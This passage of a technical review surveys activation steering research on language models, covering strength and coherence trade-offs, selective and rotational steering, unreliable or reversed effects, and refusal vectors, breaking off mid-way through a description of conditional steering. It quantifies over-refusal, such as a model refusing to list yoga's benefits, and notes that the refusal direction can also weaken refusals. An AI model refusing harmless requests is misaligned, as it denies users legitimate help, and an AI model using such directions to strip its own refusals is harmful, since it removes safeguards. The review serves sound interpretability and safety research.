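A breakdown can also look as if the steering had stopped working. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, added vectors at the first 16 of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and scored the coherence of its answers to 313 prompts:

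| α | Mean coherence (0–100) | Answers scoring above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.05 | 313 of 313 |
| 3 | 26.43 | 63 of 313 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 4 of 313 |

The behaviour that the vectors promote was almost absent both at α = 1, where the model still behaved much as usual, and at α = 5, where it produced hardly any coherent text. Cao and colleagues warn that their results do not establish a universal best strength or a phase transition (an abrupt change at a critical value). The scores in the table do not show whether the drop in coherence between α = 1 and α = 3 is sudden or gradual.

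A developer also can't copy the best α from one study to another, because the vectors differ in length and adding them at 16 layers gives a larger total push than adding one at a single layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates or stops depending on the prompt. The developer then picks the strength below that limit that produces the most of the target concept while keeping the rise in log loss under a chosen threshold. In their theory, the peak for each token also shifts from prompt to prompt, so one setting may not suit every input.

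### Steering only the states that need it

Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token's state, including states that already show the desired behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two methods that leave such states alone, using Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. A system prompt instructed the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion.

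They first trained a classifier to separate the model's states during good and bad responses. It provides a direction of length 1 and a boundary m along that direction, above which a state counts as good. Let ρ be the position of a token's state along the direction, μ the average position of the good responses, σ their standard deviation, and d the distance between the averages of the good and bad responses. The table shows where each method moves three tokens if m = 0, μ = 3 and d = 6:

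| Method | New position | Token at −4 | Token at −1 | Token at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform steering, α = 1 | ρ + αd | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Target projection, α = 0 | μ + ασ if ρ < m, otherwise ρ | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mirror projection, α = 1 | ρ + 2α(m − ρ) if ρ < m, otherwise ρ | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The token at 2 is already on the good side, but uniform steering pushes it to 8. The other two methods leave it at 2.

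In the experiments, however, these methods moved some states much further than the example suggests. For honesty in Llama, target projection worked best at α = 36, which moves every token below the boundary to 36 standard deviations above the average good response. These are standard deviations of whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. Mirror projection worked best at α = 4, which would send the token at −4 to 28. The methods did more to limit which tokens moved than how far they moved.

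The next table gives Llama's results at the chosen strengths. The first two rows show the unsteered model with a good and a bad system prompt. Llama's MMLU accuracy without steering was 82.2%.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt | 93 | 95 | | 81 | 94 | |
| Bad prompt | 24 | 94 | | 25 | 88 | |
| Uniform steering | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
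| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

All three methods reduced coherence by about the same amount when steering for honesty, partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence under the good prompt. Target projection reduced MMLU accuracy even more than uniform steering did. In Llama, many states on neutral text, such as exam questions, fell near or below the honesty boundary, so target projection pushed them as if they were dishonest. Mirror projection moves a state in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so it barely disturbed states just below the boundary. It preserved MMLU accuracy best but restored the least honesty.

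Uniform steering raised Qwen's honesty score the most, from 31 to 80, compared with 66 for target projection and 54 for mirror projection. Coherence was 92 or 93 with all three methods.

The main advantage of the two selective methods was a wider margin for error. Uniform steering got much worse after small changes in strength or layer. At high strengths in the compassion test, it reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy to below the 25% expected from guessing. It also did more damage over long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% with uniform steering but stayed stable with mirror projection.

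### Rotating the state instead of adding to it

Some evidence suggests that strong steering need not hurt a model's general ability. In *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025), the experimenters rotated part of the state instead of adding a vector. They chose a plane with two perpendicular directions of length 1: b₁, which represents the behaviour, and b₂, which captures how the behaviour's direction varies between layers. If h_P is the part of the state h that lies in this plane, steering to the angle θ gives

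h′ = h − h_P + |h_P|·(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂).

For example, if h_P has coordinates (3, 4), its length is 5, and steering to θ = 0 turns it into (5, 0). The rest of the state doesn't change, and the state's total length stays the same.

Vu and Nguyen rotated the activations of six models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in a plane to change how readily they refuse requests. They ran shortened versions of six benchmarks every 10 degrees. Scores stayed nearly level across the angles for five of the models and were sometimes higher than without steering. Only Qwen2.5-3B's scores dropped, at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. They attribute the drop to another feature that shares the plane, a problem they consider more likely in small models.

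This weakens the case that all strong steering is harmful, but it doesn't rule out a dose effect, because rotation limits how far steering can move the state. A rotation can move it by at most twice the length of h_P, while an added vector can be any length. If h_P is a tenth as long as the whole state, rotation changes the state by at most 20% of its length.

The benchmark runs also used an adaptive version that rotates a state only if it points towards refusal. States on harmless text mostly point the other way, so this version may have left many of the states in the benchmark runs unchanged. Without this restriction, the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, though the models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent throughout. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, too few to detect a loss of a few percentage points.

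### Three causes of damage

Some of the damage may come from features in the vector that are unrelated to the goal. An average difference between two sets of texts includes whatever else distinguished them, such as topic or language, and a larger α amplifies all of it. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every state in Qwen2.5-3B, refusal phrases appeared in Chinese in response to English prompts. Rotation preserves a state's length, so abnormally long states cannot have caused this.

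A researcher can test for this cause by comparing the vector with a cleaner one of the same length. If the cleaner vector does less damage while producing at least as much of the target behaviour, the unrelated features were responsible. Bas and Novak came close to this test with a "vegan" persona. Vectors built from more examples remained usable at higher strengths, which they attribute to less noise. But the difference between the positive and negative averages also shrank as they added examples, so the same multiplier may have given a smaller push. Telling the two explanations apart would require vectors of equal length.

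Strong steering can also do damage by pushing the state outside the range that later layers handled in training. If the experimenter adds a vector three times as long as the state and at right angles to it, normalization shrinks the original content to 32% of its former size, and the later layers receive mostly the steering vector.

To test whether the size of a push is enough to explain the harm, researchers can steer with a random vector of equal length. If it does as much damage, size is a sufficient explanation. If the text stays coherent, the direction matters. Researchers should also record how far the steered states lie from ordinary ones, although distance alone does not explain the damage. On Qwen, each increase in the strength of uniform compassion steering pushed states further from the average good response, up to about 100 standard deviations at the highest strength. Yet at α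 = 3, the middle of the five strengths, coherence was 95, as high as with the good prompt and no steering, so a state can apparently be very unusual in one direction without ruining the text.

The third cause is overshooting, where the push continues after the model has reached the goal. In the example with "happy" and "ecstatic", raising α from 2 to 4 hardly increases the total probability of the joy words but moves much of it from one joy word to the other. The simplified model has no later layers that could receive an unfamiliar state, so overshooting can produce a crossover without the second cause.

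To measure overshooting, a researcher can record each token's position before steering and skip tokens already past the boundary. Target and mirror projection do this, but they also reduce the total change to the model's states, so any improvement could come from keeping those states closer to their usual range. A better control would steer the same number of tokens by the same distances but choose the tokens at random. If skipping the tokens past the boundary preserves more coherence than skipping random ones, the unnecessary pushes caused the damage.

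## Whether steering works differently on inputs the model is sure about

The simplest model of steering predicts that both benefit and harm occur mainly on inputs where the language model is uncertain. In contrast, the last MLP of GPT-2 Small lowers the correct token's average probability mostly on inputs where GPT-2 Small is already confident. If steering followed the same pattern as this MLP, developers should avoid steering confident predictions. The calculations below use the simplest model of steering and are this report's own analysis.

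Suppose a language model chooses between two answers, and steering promotes one of them, the target. If the target has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals the target's logit minus the other answer's. With only two answers, the top probability, the entropy and the logit margin all rank inputs by confidence in the same order. If steering adds the same small amount d to the target's log-odds on every input, the target's probability rises by about p(1 − p)d. This increase is largest when the two answers are equally likely and close to zero when the model is nearly certain.

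| Target's probability before steering | After, d = 1 | Change | After, d = 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 0.047 | +0.029 | 0.500 | +0.482 |
| 0.119 | 0.269 | +0.150 | 0.881 | +0.762 |
| 0.500 | 0.731 | +0.231 | 0.982 | +0.482 |
| 0.881 | 0.953 | +0.072 | 0.998 | +0.117 |
| 0.982 | 0.993 | +0.011 | 0.9997 | +0.018 |

At d = 1, steering changes the target's probability by 23 percentage points when the model is evenly split and by about 1 point when it is confident. The change helps if the target is the right answer and hurts otherwise. Confidence therefore affects how much steering helps or hurts, but whether it helps overall depends on how often the target is right.

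Confidence protects an answer less when the push is strong. At d = 4, the target's probability changes most when it starts at 0.119, where the model strongly favoured the other answer. A model that always picks the likelier answer changes its choice only if the target's log-odds started between −d and 0. That corresponds to starting probabilities between 0.27 and 0.50 at d = 1, and between 0.018 and 0.50 at d = 4.

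Log loss shows a similar pattern if the model is well calibrated. Any push then raises the average loss, by about ½p(1 − p)d² when d is small. At d = 1, the exact increase is 0.120 nats when the target has a probability of 0.5 and 0.007 nats when it has a probability of 0.982. But if the model is overconfident, the harm can be greatest on confident inputs. If a target given a probability of 0.982 is right only 85% of the time, the same push raises the log loss by 0.139 nats.

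### Averages fit a fixed push

There are theoretical reasons to start from a fixed d. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, a steering vector adds the same set of numbers to the logits after every prompt, so the gap between any two tokens always shifts by the same amount. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach the same conclusion by assuming that the model represents a concept as a single direction. They treat steering as a change in the model's prior belief and examples in the prompt as evidence:

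log-odds of the target behaviour = aα + b + γNᵏ,

where α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and k are constants fitted to the data. Because k is below 1, each further example adds less evidence than the one before.

The main tests asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, after up to 128 examples of that persona's answers. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it. When the prompt contained many examples, the persona's answers were close to their maximum probability at every steering strength, so steering had little effect, as expected if steering applies a fixed push.

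Kumaran and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 27B also follow the formula closely. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Averaging the log-odds of its abstention rates under the strongest steering in each direction, then converting back to a rate, gives 27.9%.

Both comparisons use averages, which can follow a smooth curve even if individual inputs respond very differently. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to average behaviour and found that it holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini. *Why Steering Works* (2026) replaces the fixed slope with a gain that shrinks as steering gets stronger. A formula for a single choice also leaves out how, in a long answer, a small change to one word the model is undecided about can redirect everything after it.

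One method avoids some of these complications by adding a constant directly to the logits of selected tokens. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. With a constant of 1.0, which multiplies a token's odds against an unboosted one by 2.7, the model produced the intended kind of text 64.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84.5% with a constant of 1.5 (a factor of 4.5) and fell with larger ones. The paper's explanation is that the smaller constant could not overcome the model's strong preference for other words in context. That agrees with the log-odds model, but testing it would require holding the constant fixed and comparing tokens for which the model had weak and strong preferences.

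### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering affects some inputs more than others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a single trait or attitude. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the difference between the logits of the target answer and the alternative. For each question, they fitted a line to these differences against steering strength and called its slope the *steerability*. All questions in a dataset would have the same slope if steering at a given strength always changed the log-odds by the same amount.

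The slopes instead varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative. Tan and colleagues call an input with a negative slope *anti-steerable*, because the vector pushes the model away from the target. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

The answer format explains part of this. The datasets paired the target behaviour equally often with "A" and "B", or with "Yes" and "No", yet the vectors often worked better for one label than for the other. Suppose a vector adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the target behaviour but also adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". The target answer then gains 2.5 when it is "Yes" and loses 0.5 when it is "No". Half of the inputs are anti-steerable for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence, although the average effect is still +1.0. Some datasets did have two separate clusters of slopes, as this example would, but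 in many others the labels left most of the variation unexplained.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering pushed the model in the opposite direction to the one intended on about a third of all inputs, and on 3% to 50% of inputs in individual datasets. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, using a single steering strength to check the direction of the change. They also compared vectors built from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. All seven kinds shifted the model in the intended direction on average, but none clearly made steering more reliable.

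Steering does not necessarily do much damage on an anti-steerable input. A shift of −0.5 in log-odds lowers a target probability of 0.982 to 0.971, but lowers one of 0.5 to 0.38. To find out which inputs steering damages most, a researcher would need both the shift and the model's starting probability for each input, and these two studies report no such breakdown.

Tan and colleagues tested how well steering vectors transfer between prompt settings. They built a vector under one set of instructions, applied it under another, and compared its effect with that of a vector built for the second setting. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the model's average preference without steering was similar in both settings. The difference in preference correlated with transfer success at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues point out that this could make steering difficult in practice,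 because developers often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do. The correlations don't show that steering works less well on inputs the model is confident about, because a model can be equally confident in both settings.

### What predicts how well a vector works

Most explanations of unreliable steering concern the vector and the behaviour, with little attention to the model's prior preference. A steering vector is an average of activation differences. It represents the behaviour well if those differences point in similar directions, but may match few of them if they scatter. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with better-aligned differences had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

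Braun's (2026) longer thesis on the same question, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also measured how well the steering direction separates states with the target answer from states with the alternative. The score is the distance between the two groups' averages along that direction, divided by their typical standard deviation. If the averages are 2 units apart, standard deviations of 0.5 give a score of 4 and little overlap, while standard deviations of 2 give a score of 1 and heavy overlap. Behaviours with higher scores were easier to steer and had fewer anti-steerable inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability across several model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

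Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours. The correlation between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the score for the target behaviour was −0.05. Their measure of separation ignored the spread of the examples, which might hide a relationship, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the easily steered behaviours in Braun's data also tended to have larger raw differences. Braun also measured a different outcome, the shift in logits on multiple-choice questions, whereas Bas and Novak scored written answers. A larger separation gives a longer vector, which at the same multiplier is more likely to push an answer past the point where its score peaks.

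A more direct predictor is the effect the vector would have on the logits without the later layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) passes the steering direction through the unembedding and checks whether the result favours the target token. This predicted which concepts could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. In terms of the log-odds model, the method estimates d for a concept before any steering. It ranks concepts and layers, so it doesn't explain why steering works on one question but not on another about the same topic.

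In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predicted the outcome of steering for individual prompts. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts, and labelled each answer as understeered, successful or oversteered. They then trained a classifier to predict the label by comparing the model's internal states with and without the steering vector over the first few generated tokens. On concepts it had not seen in training, the classifier reached a macro-F1 score of around 0.7 (out of 1, with the three outcomes weighted equally). The direction in which the states moved was more informative about the outcome than the distance. Outcomes varied more between concepts than between prompts.

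The classifier's features don't include the model's confidence before steering, so its success neither supports nor rules out a role for confidence. Fan and colleagues also excluded every combination of prompt and concept for which the unsteered answer already showed the concept. That was sensible for measuring success, but it removed the cases where a harmful effect on inputs that need no correction would appear.

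*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) asked a model to choose between two tasks, added a preference vector to the tokens describing one task, and subtracted it from the tokens describing the other. This changed the model's choices about as much when one task was harmful and the other benign as it did in general, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. If the model had strongly preferred the benign task to begin with, a small, fixed amount of steering should have changed fewer of those choices. The steering may have been strong enough to overcome the preference, or the preference may have been weaker than one would expect from the labels. Whether a task is harmful is only a rough substitute for the model's measured probability of choosing it.

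### Ambiguous and clear sentences

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) make the most direct comparison of two kinds of input in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, where they pair ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites. For example, "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or to other people, so the rewrite is "John and Anna are married to each other". They used 907 pairs to build a steering vector for each of four types of ambiguity, and another 226 pairs to measure the vectors' effects, in seven models with about 4 to 70 billion parameters.

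The models had to say whether a sentence was ambiguous. For a sentence s, the score is

ψ(s) = log P(Yes | s) − log P(No | s).

The effect of steering is ψ with the vector added minus ψ with the same vector subtracted. *Selectivity* is the average effect on ambiguous sentences minus the average effect on clear ones. Here is an invented example:

| | ψ, vector subtracted | ψ, vector added | Effect |
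|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentence | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Clear sentence | −2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

Selectivity in this example is 0.5. Because the score is in log-odds, a push that shifted both sentences' scores by the same amount would give a selectivity of zero, however confident the model was about either sentence. The measure can therefore distinguish a real difference in the response from an apparent one caused by probabilities saturating near 0 and 1.

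Nikas and colleagues found positive selectivity, strongest in the lower-middle layers, so steering did not affect both kinds of sentence equally. They describe the effect as weak and show its size only in charts. The peak values are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest selectivity using the same pairs they measured it on. They also averaged over eleven steering strengths, from 0.1% to 200% of the typical length of the model's internal state, and at the upper end the steering vector is longer than the state it modifies.

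Ambiguity also differs from low confidence. A model can be certain that a sentence is ambiguous, or unsure whether a clear sentence is ambiguous. The formula compares steering in opposite directions and leaves out the unsteered score, so it doesn't measure how confident the model was before steering. A larger effect on ambiguous sentences also isn't necessarily more beneficial, because adding the vector makes "Yes" more likely, which is right for an ambiguous sentence but wrong for a clear one.

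In one example, steering harmed a model's response to a clear question. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the model without steering correctly answered 1935 and called the question unambiguous. With the vector added, it called the question slightly ambiguous and invented a 15th Dalai Lama, born in 1965. It still chose 1935, but its stated confidence fell from 5 to 4 out of 5.

When Nikas and colleagues used the vectors to improve calibration on ordinary questions, the gains were sporadic. On a set of open-ended questions, many of them ambiguous, steering lowered the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.543 to 0.458, but its answers overlapped less with the correct ones (F1 fell from 0.554 to 0.504). Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.127, and fine-tuning that discouraged changes outside the ambiguity directions lowered it to 0.090. A standard after-the-fact adjustment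 of the confidence scores also removed most of steering's benefit. After that adjustment, steering still made confidence more useful for decisions in only one of the seven models.

### An experiment that sorts inputs by confidence

None of the studies discussed here groups inputs by the model's confidence before steering and then reports the benefit and harm for each group. Kumaran and colleagues came closest. They recorded the model's confidence in a separate run, with no steering and no option to abstain, and later steered the model on some of the same questions. But their main steering results are averages over all 500 questions.

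A suitable test could use questions with two answers, where a user suggests one and is right half the time. The experimenter would always steer the model away from agreeing with the user and toward the other answer. Steering would then help when the user is wrong and hurt when the user is right.

The first step is to measure confidence without steering, using a reworded version of each question with the answers in both orders. The rewording matters because the model will seem unusually confident on some questions only by chance of phrasing. If the same run were used both to sort the questions and as the baseline, confidence on those questions would tend to move back towards the average in the steered run, and this could be mistaken for an effect of steering. In Kumaran and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's preferred answer in the first run was still its most probable answer other than abstaining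 82% of the time when abstaining became possible, so a separate run provides useful information.

The experimenter would then sort the questions into five groups by top probability, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, and split each group by whether the leading answer is the target. The split would separate questions where steering reinforces the model's choice from those where steering opposes it.

For each group and several steering strengths, the experiment should report the change in the target's log-odds, the log loss, the Brier score, and the numbers of wrong answers corrected and right answers spoiled. Accuracy alone could mislead, because confident groups usually contain few errors to correct. For example, if 55 of 100 answers in a group are right, and steering reverses 30% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, it corrects 13.5 answers and spoils 11, for a net gain of 2.5. If 95 of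 100 are right in a confident group, and both rates are ten times lower, steering corrects 0.15 answers and spoils 1.9, for a net loss of 1.75. A developer would do better not to steer the confident group, since steering lowers its accuracy. But steering reverses wrong answers at 1.5 times the rate of right ones in both groups, and the net effect changes sign only because the confident group has so few errors.

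Two controls would help identify the cause. The first replaces the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. The second adds the steering vector's average effect over all questions to the target's final log-odds as a constant, which reproduces the fixed-push model exactly.

| Result as confidence rises | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The benefit in log loss shrinks but never becomes a harm | Steering matters less on confident inputs, without a crossover |
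| Log loss changes from better to worse with the vector and with the constant | A crossover that a fixed push can explain, given how often the target is right in each group |
| Log loss changes from better to worse with the vector only | The network responds differently to steering when it is confident |
| The random vector does as much harm to the confident groups | The size of the push is enough to explain the harm |

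A result should count as a crossover by confidence only if the benefit in the less confident groups and the harm in the more confident ones both have confidence intervals that exclude zero. The pattern should also hold on new questions and remain after fitting a separate temperature to the steered and unsteered models. The groups would have to be large, because with 100 questions the standard error on the example's net loss of 1.75 points is about 1.4 points, too large to tell the loss from chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.3 points.

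## Refusal vectors and the cost to harmless requests

Researchers usually test refusal vectors on harmful and harmless requests separately, so their results show where this correction helps and where it hurts. Pushing the model harder towards refusal stops more harmful answers, but it also causes over-refusal, in which the model declines requests it should answer.

### Building the vector

Most later work starts from the method that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the residual stream on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at the tokens that the chat format places between the user's request and the model's reply. At each layer and position, they subtracted the average state on harmless requests from the average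 on harmful ones, which gave one candidate vector. They then used 64 further requests to choose the candidate that worked best, called r.

Adding r to a model's state on a harmless request moves that state towards the average state on harmful requests. If the average state were (4, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones, r would be (3, −1), and adding it would change a harmless request's state from (1, 3) to (4, 2). Arditi and colleagues added r at one layer, at every token, while running models on 100 ordinary instructions. The models refused these instructions, which they normally answer. Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Researchers can also use the same direction to weaken a model's refusals.

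The yoga reply is a hint that the vector may represent harmfulness as well as refusal. This is possible because the vector comes from comparing requests, not replies. According to *Minionese* (2026), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) had stopped it from refusing.

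### Eleven vectors with a similar trade-off

A model may decline a request because it would help with a crime, because the model can't do it, or because the user left out necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a separate vector for each of 11 categories of refusal, in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Vectors from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling error can't explain the differences between categories.

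They then steered each model with each vector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table gives the results for Gemma, averaged over the 11 vectors:

| Steering strength α | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.2% | 23.5% | 85.4% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 55.2% | 70.5% |
| 60 | 98.7% | 85.7% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 97.2% | 51.2% |

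Raising the steering strength α from 10 to 30 increased the refusal rate by 2 percentage points on harmful requests and by almost 32 points on harmless ones. At α = 10 the model already refused nearly all the harmful requests, so stronger steering could not raise that rate much.

The table omits α = 0 because the refusal rate without steering is uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose the requests so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind. If that rate held, weak steering towards refusal would have cut wrongful refusals from 50% to 23.5%. A refusal vector is unlikely to do that, and the model may have behaved differently in the run used to select the requests. Their results for Llama 3 have a similar problem, with 71% accuracy at α = 0 where the design requires 50%.

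Joad and colleagues conclude that all the vectors act like a single control knob. At the same strength, α = 30, the vector for unqualified professional advice made Gemma refuse 82% of the harmless requests, compared with 38% for the vector for incomplete requests. But a weaker vector at a higher strength often gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For example, the crime vector at α = 30 and the vector for requests that treat the model as a person at α = 60 each made the model refuse 66% of the harmless requests and at least 98% of the harmful ones.

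The choice of vector had a clearer effect on how Gemma refused. With the vector for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal in a sample cited the model's own limitations. With the vector for incomplete requests, about three quarters of the refusals treated the request as unclear, even though the requests were clear and harmful.

### Control without selectivity

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions a developer needs to control refusal reliably. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can both induce and suppress a behaviour, beyond which adding more brings little improvement. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

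One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. For refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything, even five directions did not give reliable control. Llama kept refusing, while in Qwen the intervention changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent.

These failures may not contradict the single control knob that Joad and colleagues describe, because they occurred in attempts to suppress refusal, whereas the knob induces it. Making a model refuse may be easier than stopping it from refusing for every reason, especially when the prompt explicitly orders it to refuse. The general refusal vectors also came from the last token of finished replies, long after the model had started to refuse, which may have made them less effective.

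Neither result means that the vector distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Wang and colleagues measured how well steering induced refusal by counting how many of 50 harmless questions the model coherently declined, so a vector that makes the model refuse everything would get a perfect score.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) helps explain this lack of selectivity by examining how the vector acts inside the model. An attention head computes scores, which determine how much it reads from each earlier position, and values, which are the information it copies from there. The researchers steered three models to refuse 100 harmless instructions, then repeated the steering while keeping either the scores or the values as they were without steering.

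| Harmless instructions refused | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, nothing held fixed | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention scores held fixed | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Attention values held fixed | 43% | 1% | 51% |

The vector therefore works mainly by changing what the attention heads copy, and hardly depends on changing which tokens they attend to. When Cheng and colleagues also counted experiments that weakened refusal, fixing the attention scores reduced the effect by an average of 8.83%, and fixing the values reduced it by 64%.

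They also showed mathematically that the vector's direct contribution to a head's values is the same for every prompt, apart from its size. In one head of Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens decodes this contribution into words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". The vector adds this content whether the question is about yoga or weapons.

About 8–11% of the connections between components from the steered layer onwards were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect. Cheng and colleagues could also set 85–96% of the vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. Trimming a vector this way does not make it selective, because the remaining entries still act on every prompt.

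### Lost ability without refusals

Refusal steering can also worsen the answers a model gives when it does not refuse. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Phi-3 Mini along one of the 24,576 directions, or features, of a sparse autoencoder trained on the state after the sixth layer. To find candidates, they recorded which features were active while the model refused a single dangerous request. They then fixed the most effective feature at a high value during every reply.

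WildGuard is a collection of safe and unsafe requests, some of them disguised. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The last column of the table shows a simpler alternative, a system prompt instruction to consider safety before answering.

| | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
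| Safe WildGuard requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so over-refusal can't explain the loss of accuracy. The feature may also affect computations unrelated to refusal, or the steering may have been strong enough to disrupt the model in general, as often happens.

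The safety instruction stopped fewer unsafe answers on WildGuard than steering did, but left accuracy almost unchanged. It did slightly better than steering against attacks spread over several turns, which succeeded 55.9% of the time without protection, 32.6% with the feature at 12 and 29.4% with the instruction. Both methods also made the model refuse more of the safe questions in XSTest, which tests over-refusal with alarming but harmless wording such as "How can I kill a Python process?". The model refused 21.6% of these questions without protection, 45.6% with the feature at 12 and 55.2% with the instruction.

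### What one stopped answer costs

A developer cannot judge from refusal rates alone whether steering is worthwhile, because most services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful, and steering raises the refusal rate by 18 percentage points on harmful requests and by 6 on harmless ones. Steering then stops 36 harmful answers and causes 588 wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful answer matters more than avoiding about 16 wrongful refusals.

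In general, the number of wrongful refusals for each harmful answer stopped is

((1 − π) / π) × (b / g),

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, g is the rise in refusals of harmful requests and b is the rise in refusals of harmless ones. In the example, (1 − π)/π is 49 and b/g is one third. If half of all requests were harmful, as in a balanced test set, the same steering would cause only one wrongful refusal for every three harmful answers it stopped. If one request in a thousand were harmful, it would cause 333 for each one.

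The formula can also be applied to the WildGuard results for Phi-3 Mini, again assuming that 2% of requests are harmful:

| Change in steering | Rise on unsafe requests | Rise on safe requests | Wrongful refusals per harmful answer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to 10 | 32.3 points | 34.6 points | 52 |
| 10 to 12 | 5.4 points | 27.7 points | 253 |
| None to 12 | 37.7 points | 62.3 points | 81 |

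Suppose a developer would accept 100 wrongful refusals to stop one harmful answer. Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 causes 253 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful answer stopped, so the developer should stay at 10, even though steering at 12 causes only 81 per harmful answer stopped when compared with no steering. To find the best strength, developers should therefore check this ratio for each increase as well as for the total.

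These costs are probably overestimates for ordinary traffic, because some of WildGuard's safe requests are written to resemble attacks. But they leave out the accuracy lost on questions the model still answers.

### Conditional steering

The cost falls if the vector acts only on harmful requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed a gate for this purpose, known as CAST. Besides the refusal vector v, it uses a condition vector c that represents a type of request. The gate measures the similarity s between the state h and the part of h that lies along c, and compares it with a threshold θ:

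h′ = h + αv if s > θ, and h′ = h otherwise.

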